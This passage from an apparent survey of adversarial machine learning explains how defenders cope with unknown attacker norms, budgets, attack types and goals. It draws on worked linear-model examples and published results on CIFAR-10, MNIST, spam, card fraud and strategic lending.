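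Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs, by an amount that depends on the set, so a learner who overstates the attacker's budget gives up clean accuracy unnecessarily. Bunzel compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, the robust models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 3.50 points less accurate at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ2 set is weaker, since moving all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 covers an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. About half of Bunzel's comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a clean accuracy for the exact one, but the CIFAR-10 gaps for exact matches are similar (7.92 and 4.04 points).

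### The linear case

For a linear model, nobody has to search for the worst change, because a short formula gives it. Suppose the model computes w·x + b and predicts class +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. For an example with the correct label y, the margin is

y (w·x + b).

The prediction is right when the margin is positive. An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the margin by y w·δ. If she can use any δ of size at most ε, her best choice lowers the margin by

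ε × (the maximum of w·u over all u of size at most 1).

The maximum in brackets is the dual norm of the weights, written ‖w‖\*. It depends on which norm limits the attacker:

| The attacker's limit | Dual norm of the weights |
|---|---|
| The largest change to any feature (ℓ∞) | The sum of the weights, ignoring signs |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | The straight-line length of w |
| The sum of all changes (ℓ1) | The largest weight, ignoring signs |

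In the first case she moves every feature by the full amount, so all the weights count. In the last case she does best to put the whole change into the feature with the largest weight. For the two-feature spam filter from the first section, with weights 1 and −1 and a budget of 2, the formula gives losses of 4, 2.83 and 2, the same drops in score as before.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use the equivalent result for models that predict a number. The worst squared error on an example is

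(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖\*)².

Training against the worst change therefore amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights. The attacker's norm determines how that size is measured. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values, as in the Lasso, a standard method that tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted both the Lasso and a model trained against the worst change to data on 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables each, and got almost the same weights.

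### One message, two models and two attackers

Two hypothetical models use the same 100 features. Model A puts a weight of 0.1 on each feature. Model B puts a weight of 1 on one feature and ignores the rest. Both classify the same message correctly, with a margin of 0.4.

| The attacker's limit | Margin that A loses | Margin that B loses |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature can move by 0.05 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
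| All the movements add up to at most 1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| The straight-line distance is at most 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |

The first attacker fools only A, and the second fools only B. The two models do equally well against the third. A learner who expects the first attacker will pick B, which fails if the second attacker turns up instead. Adversarial training leads to the same mistake automatically, because with an ℓ∞ set, the penalty on the sum of the weights pushes the model towards B.

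The effect of training against the wrong set can grow with the number of features, p. A learner who prepares for a straight-line limit keeps the length of w small, but the sum of the weights can still be up to √p times that length. Model A reaches this maximum, with a length of 1 and a sum of 10. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an analogous result for the regression model that fits the training data exactly with the shortest possible w. Their upper bound on the extra error that an ℓ∞ attack causes in this model grows with √p.

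One compromise in this example is to spread the model's weight evenly over 20 features, at about 0.22 each, which also gives it a length of 1. The model then loses 0.22 of margin to each attacker, so it withstands both if its margin also starts at 0.4. But real features are not equally informative, and spreading the weight differently would usually change the clean margin.

### When only the budget is wrong

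If the learner has the right norm but the wrong number, the linear formula shows how quickly the protection runs out. The prediction holds as long as

ε < margin / ‖w‖\*.

Each extra unit of budget reduces the margin by the same amount, so there is no sudden drop at the budget used in training. Neural networks can behave differently. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy held up to that budget and fell sharply soon after.

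Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, examined a network trained in the same way and found a likely cause. Its first layer had learned a rule specific to MNIST and to the budget used in training. The layer subtracts the budget from each pixel and sets any negative result to zero. Because most pixels in MNIST are black, this removes any change to them smaller than the budget but lets part of a larger one through.

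A budget can also be too large. An attacker who can move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart. Mądry and colleagues make this point about an earlier paper that claimed 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which was possible only because the paper's one-step attack was too weak.

Ribeiro and colleagues give the exact budget at which adversarial training stops learning anything in linear regression. Suppose there are two training examples, one with a feature value of 2 and an output of 1, the other with −2 and −1. Once the budget reaches 2, the attacker can move both feature values to zero, and the best robust model predicts zero for every input. With more examples and features, the threshold is ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁, where X holds the feature values, y holds the outputs, and the norm in the numerator is the one that limits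 the attacker. The learner can quickly compute this threshold before training to check a proposed budget.

The learner can also avoid committing to a single budget by using certificates that hold at many radii. For a linear model, margin / ‖w‖\* gives each input its own radius, in any norm he chooses. Randomised smoothing, which averages over noisy copies of an input, gives each input a radius in straight-line distance. He can then plot, for one trained model, the share of test inputs with a correct answer and a radius of at least 0.25, at least 0.5, and so on. Someone who later learns the attacker's budget can read off the matching figure, though a certificate leaves open the other questions about security raised in the previous section.

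With smoothing, the learner still has to guess the attacker's budget, because the noise level limits the radius he can certify. If he classifies 100,000 noisy copies of an input and they all get the same label, the largest radius he can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.25, he can't certify a radius above 0.95 for any input. More noise raises that limit, but it also obscures more of the image and usually lowers accuracy.

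### When the attack is of a different kind

Getting the norm wrong is a mild error, since both attackers in the 100-feature example adjust the same features. An attacker might also change an image in a way that no limit on pixel values describes well. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained a network against ℓ2 changes with a budget of 0.5, then attacked it in three other ways. StAdv, a spatial attack, shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness, and had a budget of 0.05 in its own units. ReColor changes the colours, and had a budget of 0.06. The third was an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255.

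They also trained a second network with an added penalty. Before a classifier picks a class, it computes a score, called a logit, for each one. The penalty is the largest distance that an ℓ2 attack within the budget can move these scores from their values on the clean picture.

| | Trained on ℓ2 attacks | Trained on ℓ2 attacks with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean pictures** | 91.17% | 89.43% |
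| **ℓ2 attack** | 69.70% | 69.84% |
| **Spatial attack** | 2.08% | 48.23% |
| **ℓ∞ attack** | 28.41% | 34.00% |
| **Colour attack** | 44.94% | 65.46% |
| **Worst of the four for each picture** | 1.24% | 31.27% |
| **Training time** | 8.7 hours | 17.2 hours |

Without the penalty, the network withstood the attack it had trained on but failed almost completely against the spatial one. Someone who tested it only on ℓ2 attacks would have reported a robust accuracy of nearly 70% and missed the problem.

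The penalty made a large difference, though it lowered clean accuracy by just under two points and doubled the training time. Dai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some benefit. They prove that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of two distances, plus a small term for sampling error. Each distance is the furthest that one of the attacks can move the scores, averaged over examples. Training with the penalty shrinks the distance for the known attack. But the learner can't compute the distance for an unseen attack, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy against it, and the improvement on the spatial attack is an experimental finding.

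Accuracy under the spatial attack also depends on how heavily the learner weights the penalty. The 48.23% was measured with a weight of 1. In a separate experiment with a weight of 0.5, accuracy under the spatial attack was only 17.44%, while accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was almost the same at 70.29%. A learner who knows only about ℓ2 attacks would therefore see little difference between the two settings.

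### Testing on attacks that nobody trained for

In 2019, Kaufmann and colleagues built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for this situation. Its eight core attacks include ones that add artificial snow or a wood-grain pattern, distort the picture elastically, or exploit JPEG compression. A researcher trains the defence without these attacks and then measures how well it withstands them.

Dai and colleagues ran these eight attacks along with their own four. Their ordinary ℓ2-trained network had an average accuracy of 44.25% over the twelve, ranging from 0.79% on the spatial attack to 80.30% on one called Glitch. When the attacker could pick the worst of the twelve for each picture, the network classified only 0.10% of pictures correctly. Adding a penalty raised the average by about five points. The highest accuracy against such an attacker was 8.36%, from a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks with a penalty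 based on random noise.

The average and worst-case results for the same networks are very different. The average is informative if the learner expects a range of attackers who each know one method, but he needs the worst-case figure if he expects one attacker who knows all twelve. No network in the comparison did well against that attacker, and the benchmark contains only attacks that were already known.

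Another approach is to choose a set that already covers many kinds of change. Mądry and colleagues wanted their ℓ∞ ball to capture which pictures look alike, and left better measures of visual similarity to later research. In 2021, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the difference between two pictures by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them, and trained classifiers on the worst picture within a given distance of each original. A slight warp or change of colour can then fall in the same set as faint noise, even though it changes the pixel values much more.

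This better fits an attacker who has to escape notice, provided the network's measure of similarity roughly matches people's. It doesn't suit an attacker who has no need to hide, such as the pirate who streams a cropped boxing match. Dai and colleagues also judge that defences built for unforeseen attacks, including Laidlaw's, aren't highly robust across different attacks. A learner who kept such a defence unchanged would spend no time on updates but would have a much higher loss on the attacks he knows about.

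### Training on several sets at once

A learner who can list several kinds of attack can train on all of them, and Tramèr and Boneh describe two ways to do it. In "max" training, the learner runs every attack on each picture and trains on the result with the highest loss. This prepares the model for an attacker who picks the best method for each input, which is usually the right assumption for security. In "avg" training, the learner trains on all the results, which lowers the average error over the attack types.

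There may be no single model that withstands them all. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple task that resembles the choice between models A and B. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features that are each shifted only slightly towards it. One attacker can move every feature by twice that shift. The other can change the features by a total of at most 2.

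No classifier can cope with both attackers. Suppose the first attacker receives an example labelled +1. She shifts all the weak features so that they look as though they came from class −1, and leaves the strong one alone. The second attacker receives an example labelled −1, flips the sign of the strong feature, and leaves the weak ones alone. In both cases the strong feature now leans towards +1 and the weak ones towards −1, with exactly the same probabilities. A classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so any answer it gives is wrong for one of them. Averaged over the two attackers and both labels, its error is at least 50%, no better than giving the same answer every time.

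Real data needn't have this structure, and the conflict was milder in experiments. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one, and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255. A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks was 71.0% accurate against them, but only 16.4% accurate when the attacker could use either kind. Max training raised the second figure to 61.1%. The best they could have hoped for was 66.2%, the accuracy of a network trained and tested only on ℓ1 attacks, so covering both sets lowered accuracy by about five points.

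The result for three norms on MNIST was much worse. Training with ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together produced a network that was only about 50% accurate. Its accuracy had looked higher under gradient attacks because of the first layer described earlier. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can brighten a few black pixels enough to get past the subtraction, but until she does, the layer's output stays at zero and the gradient doesn't show that a larger change would work. The attacks used in training had the same problem, so the network never trained on the changes that could fool it.

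An attacker may also combine methods. If she spends half her budget on each of the first two limits in the 100-feature example, Model A loses 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, less than the 0.5 it loses to the better method alone. For linear models and norm limits, dividing the budget this way never beats the best single method. Rotation is different because it moves features to new positions instead of adding something to them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ changes and on small rotations and shifts, and it was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one of the two. When she could combine a smaller rotation with a smaller ℓ∞ change, accuracy fell to 56.0%. A threat model that lists several attacks should therefore specify whether the attacker can combine them.

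The compute needed for both methods grows in proportion to the number of attack types, since the learner has to run every attack on every picture. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) argues that training must cover all the sets but need not use them all at the same time, and proposes a method based on that idea that takes less compute. Dai and colleagues tested a version that picks one attack at random for each batch. With their four attacks on CIFAR-10, it took 13 hours, compared with 61 for max training, but its accuracy against the worst of the four was 30.76%, compared with 37.44% for max training.

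### Updating the model when a new attack appears

All of this assumes that the learner knows the attacks before he trains. Dai and colleagues consider a learner who hears of them one at a time, for example as research groups publish them. They replace the single requirement of a low loss with two limits and a grace period. Shortly after a new attack appears, the learner accepts a higher loss. By the end of the grace period, he must bring the loss on every attack known so far below a stricter limit. Someone writing a threat model can then acknowledge that its list of attacks is incomplete and still set a standard that can be checked.

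Continuing to train an existing network on a new attack may make it less robust to the old one. After ten more rounds of training on the spatial attack alone, a network first trained on ℓ2 attacks improved from 2.08% to 54.50% accuracy against the spatial attack, but fell from 69.70% to 45.45% against the ℓ2 attack. With the penalty in both stages, it ended at 61.50% against the spatial attack and 62.22% against the ℓ2 attack.

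Dai and colleagues then added the ℓ∞ and colour attacks in turn. The table compares two ways of updating the network with two ways of training a new one on all four attacks. Both updating methods keep using the old attacks. The first updating method trains on the worst known attack for each picture. The second picks one attack for each batch, favouring those the network handles badly, and adds the penalty.

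| Method | Hours after the fourth attack appears | Total hours | Accuracy against the worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network, max training | 61.1 | 61.1 | 37.44% |
| New network, one random attack per batch | 13.2 | 13.2 | 30.76% |
| Updates with max training, no penalty | 8.5 | 26.8 | 36.02% |
| Updates with one attack per batch and the penalty | 3.4 | 26.9 | 34.92% |

Plain updates with max training ended slightly ahead for the same total time. Using one attack per batch makes each update faster, and the penalty recovers most of the accuracy this loses. Without the penalty at any stage, the same method took 2.3 hours for the last update but reached only 29.44%. The penalty also makes the network less vulnerable to attacks the learner doesn't yet know about. At the start, when the learner knew only about ℓ2 attacks, accuracy against the worst of the four attacks was 31.27% with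 the penalty and 1.24% without it. On the study's two other datasets, training a new network on all the attacks gave better results than updating, so a learner with enough time may prefer to start again.

### What theory can promise without a known set

The experiments don't show how much a learner could achieve in principle without knowing the set. With only clean examples and no information about the attacker, he can't guarantee anything useful, because for any filter that blocks some messages and accepts others, some conceivable attacker could turn a blocked message into an accepted one.

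Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) therefore study a learner who doesn't know the set but can see attacks on his current model. To see how this helps, suppose an email provider has 1,000 candidate filters, at least one of which correctly classifies everything the spammer can produce. The provider doesn't know which filter that is or what the spammer can produce.

1. The provider classifies each message by a majority vote of the remaining filters.
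2. Someone finds an altered message that fools the vote, and the provider learns its correct label.
3. The provider discards every filter that got this message wrong. Since the vote was wrong, that is at least half of them.

The good filter never gets a message wrong, so it always survives. Each successful attack at least halves the list, so after nine successful attacks only the good filter can remain. The provider has found a robust filter without writing down a perturbation set. In general, with N candidates, at most log₂ N attacks can succeed.

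Montasser and colleagues extend this to infinite collections of models. Their bounds replace log₂ N with the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time. This dimension is infinite for some simple collections, such as all the possible cut-offs on a continuous score, because an opponent can always find another input between the cut-offs that remain.

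The assumptions are demanding. One of the candidates must be perfectly robust, and someone must find the attacks and label them correctly. To guarantee that the final model is robust even on the training examples, the learner needs an attacker who finds a successful change whenever one exists. For neural networks, this requires the same hard search as before. To extend the guarantee to new messages, the learner also needs enough training examples.

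Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) study a learner that knows a little more: it has a family of sets that contains the true one, but doesn't know which one that is. They show that if this learner can consult a perfect attacker, it can succeed with some collections whose Littlestone dimension is infinite.

The shape of the family of possible attack sets makes a big difference. Suppose the learner knows that the attacker's set is a ball in a certain norm, with one of five possible radii, and that some candidate model is robust at the true radius. Without seeing any attacks, he can look for the largest of these radii at which a candidate still classifies every training example correctly under the worst change. That radius is at least as large as the true one, and a model that withstands a larger ball also withstands every smaller ball inside it. On real data, usually no candidate is perfect at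 any useful radius, so he has to weigh robustness at the larger radii against accuracy on clean inputs.

This shortcut works because each ball contains all the smaller ones, but an ℓ∞ ball and an ℓ1 ball often overlap without either containing the other. If the family consists of the two sets in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, no classifier can do well against both, so the learner has to find out which attacker he faces.

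## Allowing for a goal the learner does not know

A perturbation set describes what the attacker can do to an input, but not what she wants the model to output. Bob, the forecaster in the stock example, didn't know her goal, so he prepared for the most harmful change in the set, whoever might want to make it. His other options all relied on knowledge he didn't claim to have.

| Approach | What the learner must know | How it can fail |
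|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | The perturbation set and his own loss | He protects against errors that nobody wants to cause, and has less protection left for the rest |
| Weight errors by harm | What each wrong output costs him | An error he thought harmless turns out to matter |
| Hold a probability distribution over goals | The possible goals and how likely each is | The real goal is missing from his list, or he thought it unlikely |
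| Assume a known goal | The attacker's gains and costs | The attacker has different ones |

### A spammer whose costs and gains the learner knows

The oldest of these models, from *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), makes the strongest assumption, that a spam filter and a spammer each know the other's costs and gains. Each feature the spammer changes has a cost, and she gains a fixed amount if the message gets through. She looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message past the filter, and makes them only if their total cost is less than her gain.

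Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above zero, and her pitch scores 3. She has three possible edits:

| Edit | Lowers the score by | Costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Add some ordinary words | 1.5 | 1 |
| Break up a suspicious word with punctuation | 2 | 2 |
| Leave out the price | 3.5 | 4 |

Her cheapest way past the filter is to make the first two edits, which cost 3 in total. She makes them if a delivered message is worth 5 to her, but not if it is worth 2, in which case the filter blocks her original pitch.

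A learner who knows all these numbers can predict the exact message she will send and choose the filter that does best on the mail he expects after her edits. Suppose she sends 40 copies a day, and 10 legitimate messages a day have the same features as the edited pitch. The learner blocks messages with those features unless losing a legitimate message is more than four times as bad as delivering a spam message. He expects no spam in the form of the original pitch, so he lets that form through if even one legitimate message looks like it.

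Suppose the learner was wrong, and a delivered message is worth only 2 to the attacker, so she sends the pitch unedited. The new filter delivers all 40 copies, which the old filter would have blocked, and also blocks 10 legitimate messages. A cautious learner would keep blocking the original pitch, departing from the calculation because he doubts its assumptions.

In experiments on spam, Dalvi and colleagues report that a filter built this way can achieve much higher utility than one trained in the ordinary way. This result assumes that the learner knows the spammer's costs and benefits, which they call unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. They also assume that the spammer believes the filter takes no account of her. If she knew about the new filter in the example, she would send the original pitch on purpose, and earlier sections gave reasons not to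 rely on her ignorance.

### Weighting errors by the harm they do

A learner may know very little about attackers and still know which errors would do the most harm. A bank that reads handwritten cheques loses far more if its system reads a 1 as a 9 than if it reads a 1 as a 2. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) represents this knowledge as a cost matrix C. The entry C_jk is the harm done when an attacker makes the model classify an input from class j as class k. An entry of zero means that the error doesn't matter to the learner.

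Their method builds on certified training, in which the learner computes a provable lower bound J_k on how far the correct class stays ahead of class k, for every change within the budget. If J_k is positive, no allowed change can make the model choose k over the correct class. Training then minimises

the ordinary loss on clean inputs + α × the average of log(1 + Σ_k C_jk exp(−J_k)),

where the average covers examples from classes with at least one costly error, with each such class counting equally, and α sets how much robustness matters compared with clean accuracy. An error with zero cost drops out of the sum. With J = 2 and a cost of 1, a single error adds about 0.13 to the second term. With a cost of 64, it adds about 2.27, so training puts much more effort into raising that bound.

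Zhang and Evans compared this with the same kind of certified training applied to all errors equally. They used small networks on MNIST, where an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on CIFAR-10, where the limit was 2/255. The table shows the share of relevant test pictures for which the proof failed, which is an upper bound on how often an attacker within these limits could succeed.

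| Error the learner wants to prevent | Trained against all errors | Trained with the cost matrix |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: a 4 read as a 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: any other digit read as a 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST: an 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST: an odd digit read as any other digit | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| CIFAR-10: a frog read as a bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: a dog read as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% |

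The learner gains more from knowing a narrow goal than a broad one. Protecting one pair of digits cut the failures by about 90%, while protecting half of all possible errors cut them by about 30%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed on MNIST and improved on CIFAR-10, where the error rate fell from 31.80% to 27.88% in the frog-and-bird task. Zhang and Evans think training against every error uses much of a network's capacity on errors that don't matter.

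They also tried graded costs, loosely based on a cheque forger who wants to turn small digits into larger ones. The cost was the square of the difference between the two digits, so reading a 1 as a 9 cost 64 and reading it as a 2 cost 1. The average cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947 per picture. This measure adds up the costs of all the errors that the learner can't rule out for a picture. If a 3 could become either a 5 or an 8, it counts 4 + 25 = 29, although the forger can turn it into only one of them. A bank estimating its losses should take the larger of the two costs instead.

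These experiments, on toy data with invented costs, show how much a correct matrix helps. The figures in the table cover only the errors that the learner chose to protect against, so they don't measure the loss from protecting against the wrong ones. That loss is a concern because the second term of the training objective does nothing to discourage errors with zero cost.

A zero in the cost matrix can also mean two things. Zhang and Evans define the costs as harm to whoever deploys the model. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) applies a similar matrix to smoothed classifiers. It also describes the entries as potential harm, but treats a zero as a sign that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause the error. The learner can usually work out the harm from his own business. But to enter a zero for a harmful error because no attacker would want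 to cause it, he has to know something about every possible attacker.

### The stock example with a narrower goal

Which price Bob should verify depends on this distinction. In the example from Alfeld and colleagues, he should verify Thursday's price if errors in both Friday's and Saturday's forecasts hurt him, but Wednesday's if only Saturday's forecast matters. The table adds the case where only Friday's forecast matters.

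| What hurts Bob | Worst loss if he verifies Wednesday | Worst loss if he verifies Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on both days | 3.81 | 3.25 |
| Errors in Saturday's forecast only | 1.56 | 2.25 |
| Errors in Friday's forecast only | 2.25 | 1.00 |

The rows differ in the harm to Bob, and learning what Alice wants isn't enough to change his decision. Suppose Bob finds out that she only cares about Saturday, but an error on either day still costs him money. If she wants to move Saturday's forecast as far as possible, she puts her whole budget on whichever price he leaves unverified, and he loses 3.81 or 3.25 as before. If she only wants to raise Saturday's forecast by 1, doing so also moves Friday's, and Bob loses 2.44 if he verified Wednesday and 1.44 if he verified Thursday. In both cases he should still verify Thursday.

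The table also shows that worst-case protection, which is commonly argued to be always safe, can leave Bob open to a larger loss than necessary. If only Saturday matters, he can lose up to 2.25, which is 44% more than he would risk by verifying Wednesday, and he gets nothing in return for the extra risk. His guarantee still holds, since he prepared for a loss of up to 3.25.

A wrong guess in the other direction can be worse. If Bob verifies Wednesday because he thinks only Saturday matters, but Friday matters too, his worst loss is 17% higher than it had to be. If only Friday matters, his worst loss is 2.25 instead of 1.00. So Bob should narrow his protection only if he has good evidence about which days matter to him, such as a contract that pays out on Saturday's forecast alone.

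### Several possible attackers

Often the learner has some idea of who might attack him but can't tell which attacker he is facing. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, model this as a Bayesian game with a set of attacker types. An attacker of type i gains U_i(v) if an input v gets through and loses D_i(v) if the learner catches it. The learner knows how likely each type is.

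Instead of a fixed rule, he chooses a probability π(v) of flagging each input. An attacker of type i who submits v can then expect to gain

U_i(v) − π(v) × (U_i(v) + D_i(v)).

The learner sets a cap G_i on what each type can gain. To enforce it, he must flag v with a probability of at least

(U_i(v) − G_i) / (U_i(v) + D_i(v)).

The learner works this out for every type and uses the largest result, or zero if none is positive. Lower caps reduce his losses to attackers but cause more false alarms, so he chooses the caps that best balance the two. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that no strategy gives him a better guaranteed average result. He therefore has to choose only one number, the cap, for each attacker type, however many different inputs there are.

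They illustrate this with 284,807 card payments made in Europe in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. The fraudster gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and loses nothing if it doesn't. Blocking a valid payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of the amount. Under the resulting rule, the bank never flags a payment below the cap G, and flags a payment of amount A above G with probability 1 − G/A. With a cap of €70, the bank flags a €140 payment half the time and a €700 payment 90% of the time. The fraudster's expected gain is €70 from either, so he can't raise it by choosing a different amount.

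The best cap depends on how common fraud is and how much false alarms cost. If a share p of payments is fraudulent, we can calculate from Roussillon and Loiseau's formula that the best cap is the amount that a fraction p / ((1 − p)ℓ) of valid payments exceed. That fraction is about 29% when ℓ = 0.006 and about 2% when ℓ = 0.074. This fits their results, in which the bank flags a €700 payment about 90% of the time when ℓ = 0.006 and about 10% of the time when ℓ = 0.074.

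This example has only one type of fraudster, so it doesn't test how well the method copes with uncertainty. Suppose a second type makes small payments to find out which stolen cards still work, then sells each working card for €100. The bank in the example never flags a payment under €70, so these thieves succeed every time. If the bank adds them to its list with a cap of €80, it has to flag every payment, however small, at least 20% of the time. The false alarms are justified only if such thieves are common enough. If the bank leaves them off the list, its existing caps don't limit what they gain.

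Roussillon and Loiseau assume that both sides know everything about the game except the attacker's type. That includes each type's payoffs and probability. They relax part of this assumption by showing that the learner can find a good strategy from labelled data without knowing each type's probability, but it still needs to know each type's payoffs.

Ríos Insua and colleagues, who wrote the Bayesian survey of adversarial machine learning mentioned earlier, reject the assumption that each side knows the other's utilities. In their approach, the learner describes only his own uncertainty, and the attacker doesn't have to share it or know about it. In outline, he does the following for each defence he is considering:

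1. He draws a possible attacker at random from his beliefs about what attackers want and know.
2. He works out what that attacker would do against the defence.
3. He repeats this many times, which gives him a forecast of the attacks to expect.
4. He calculates his average loss under that forecast.

He then picks the defence with the lowest average loss.

Bob could use a simple version of this. Suppose he thinks that either Saturday's forecast alone will matter, with probability q, or Friday's alone. His expected worst loss is

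2.25 − 0.69q if he verifies Wednesday, and 1 + 1.25q if he verifies Thursday.

He should verify Wednesday if q is above about 0.65. Comparing worst cases doesn't help him choose, because each action has a worst loss of 2.25 over the two possibilities. Even a rough estimate of q would be enough for him to decide.

The weakness of this approach is that the probabilities may depend on the defence. If Bob announces that he will verify Wednesday, people who profit from a wrong forecast for Friday have more reason to attack him, while those who care about Saturday have less. A value of q based on past attacks would then be out of date as soon as he acted on it. Bob therefore has to estimate both who would attack him under each defence and what they would do. An average also doesn't limit the loss from any single attack, which matters to a learner who couldn't survive a very large one.

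### When several replies suit the attacker equally well

Even a learner who knows exactly what the attacker wants may be unable to predict what she will do. Suppose a spammer earns a fixed fee for each delivered message and doesn't care what the message contains. Against filter A, she can deliver either a harmless advert, which gives the learner a loss of 1, or a link to a fake bank, which gives him a loss of 9. Against filter B, she can deliver only one kind of message, which gives him a loss of 4. The learner picks A, expecting a loss of 1, if he assumes she breaks ties in his favour, and picks B if he assumes she breaks them against him.

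The pessimistic assumption is better for modelling an attack. The learner has no reason to expect a spammer to help him, and if she does choose the harmless advert, his loss is smaller than he planned for. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* builds a classifier on this assumption. The learner trains it on real messages and on spam that a simulated attacker generates in response to the classifier.

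The paper tests this on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007, and on about 3.2 million Amazon reviews from 1998 to 2014, some of them fake. In each case the classifier trained on the earliest 2,000 items and then classified later ones, year by year. An ordinary classifier got steadily worse on the emails. The pessimistic model generally did worse than the ordinary one on emails up to 2001 and better in later years. On the reviews, it was worse or no better in 2004 and 2005 and consistently better afterwards. Preparing for an attacker who hasn't arrived yet therefore makes the learner do worse in the first few years.

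The results also depended on how much simulated spam was added. They were best when it equaled 5% or 7.5% of the real spam in the training data. Adding 25% gave the worst results for emails in every year but one, and the paper suggests that so much simulated spam no longer resembles what spammers send. A learner who has to choose the amount in advance can't know which value will work best in ten years, so the results for the best setting somewhat overstate how well the method would do in practice. The results were also highly sensitive to where the search for the attacker's best reply started.

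In most later years, the model outperformed Brückner and Scheffer's earlier one for at least one setting. The models differ in several ways, including how they represent text and how the attacker creates spam, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the treatment of ties.

Exact ties are also a narrow concern. If the fake bank link earned the spammer 1% less than the advert, there would be no tie, and a learner who trusted his figures would go back to filter A, even though nobody knows a spammer's income to within 1%. A more careful learner would prepare for every reply that comes close to the spammer's best one, with a margin as wide as his uncertainty about her gains. This is the pessimistic model if the margin is zero, and Bob's worst case if the margin is wide enough to cover everything she can do.

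### When caution itself does harm

So far, overestimating the attacker has made the learner less accurate or less efficient, but his guarantee has held. That stops being true when people who deserve a good outcome also change their inputs to get it. Research on strategic classification studies this situation, for example among people applying for loans, jobs or university places. The learner knows that they all want a positive decision, but he may not know how much effort or money it takes them to change their features, and therefore how far they will go.

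Suppose a lender scores applicants. Half have a true score of 5 and would repay, and the rest have a true score of 3 and would default. Anyone can raise their score by up to some limit, for example by opening another account, and will do so if it gets them the loan. The lender thinks the limit is 2 and sets the cut-off at 6.

| How far applicants can really raise their scores | Good applicants can reach | Bad applicants can reach | Result |
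|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | The lender refuses everyone |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | Every decision is right |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | The lender approves everyone |

If the lender knows the limit, he can allow for it and make no mistakes. If he overestimates it, he refuses every good applicant, because he was relying on them to raise their scores further than they can. Overestimating is therefore not safe here, although it was with norm balls.

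Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that this problem is general for linear classifiers. For any two cost functions of the kind they study that weight the features differently, however slightly, there is a population for which a perfect classifier exists under each cost function, but every classifier that is perfect under one is wrong half the time under the other. They chose that population to make the mistake as damaging as possible, so the result rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show what usually happens.

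Their second result covers a more ordinary case, with two equally common groups whose features follow normal distributions with the same spread in every direction. If the lender misjudges how far applicants will move, his cut-off is off by the same distance. When each group's centre is 3 standard deviations from the ideal boundary, their formula gives these increases in the error rate:

| Error in the expected movement, in standard deviations | Extra errors, in percentage points |
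|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 24.9 |
| 5 | 48.7 |

A small error in the expected movement is therefore fairly harmless, but a small error about costs can cause a large error about movement. If a loan is worth 1 to an applicant and each extra point on her score costs 0.1, she will raise her score by at most 10 points. If each point costs 0.2, she will raise it by at most 5. The same error of 0.1 hardly matters when a point costs about 2, because the limit is then about half a point either way. The learner most needs accurate cost estimates for the features that are easiest to change.

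Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld focus on learners who must commit to one classifier without trying out several to see how people respond. They mention financial regulation, where repeated trials may be impossible, and testing in education, where they may be unethical. Such a learner should name a range of plausible costs and look for the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over that range. They give an efficient method for this search and prove that, with high probability, the resulting classifier's error rate under any cost in the range is at most the lowest worst-case loss that any classifier could achieve, plus terms that shrink with more training data and computation. The loss in this bound is a smoother one that is never smaller than the error rate, so the real error rate may be lower than the bound.

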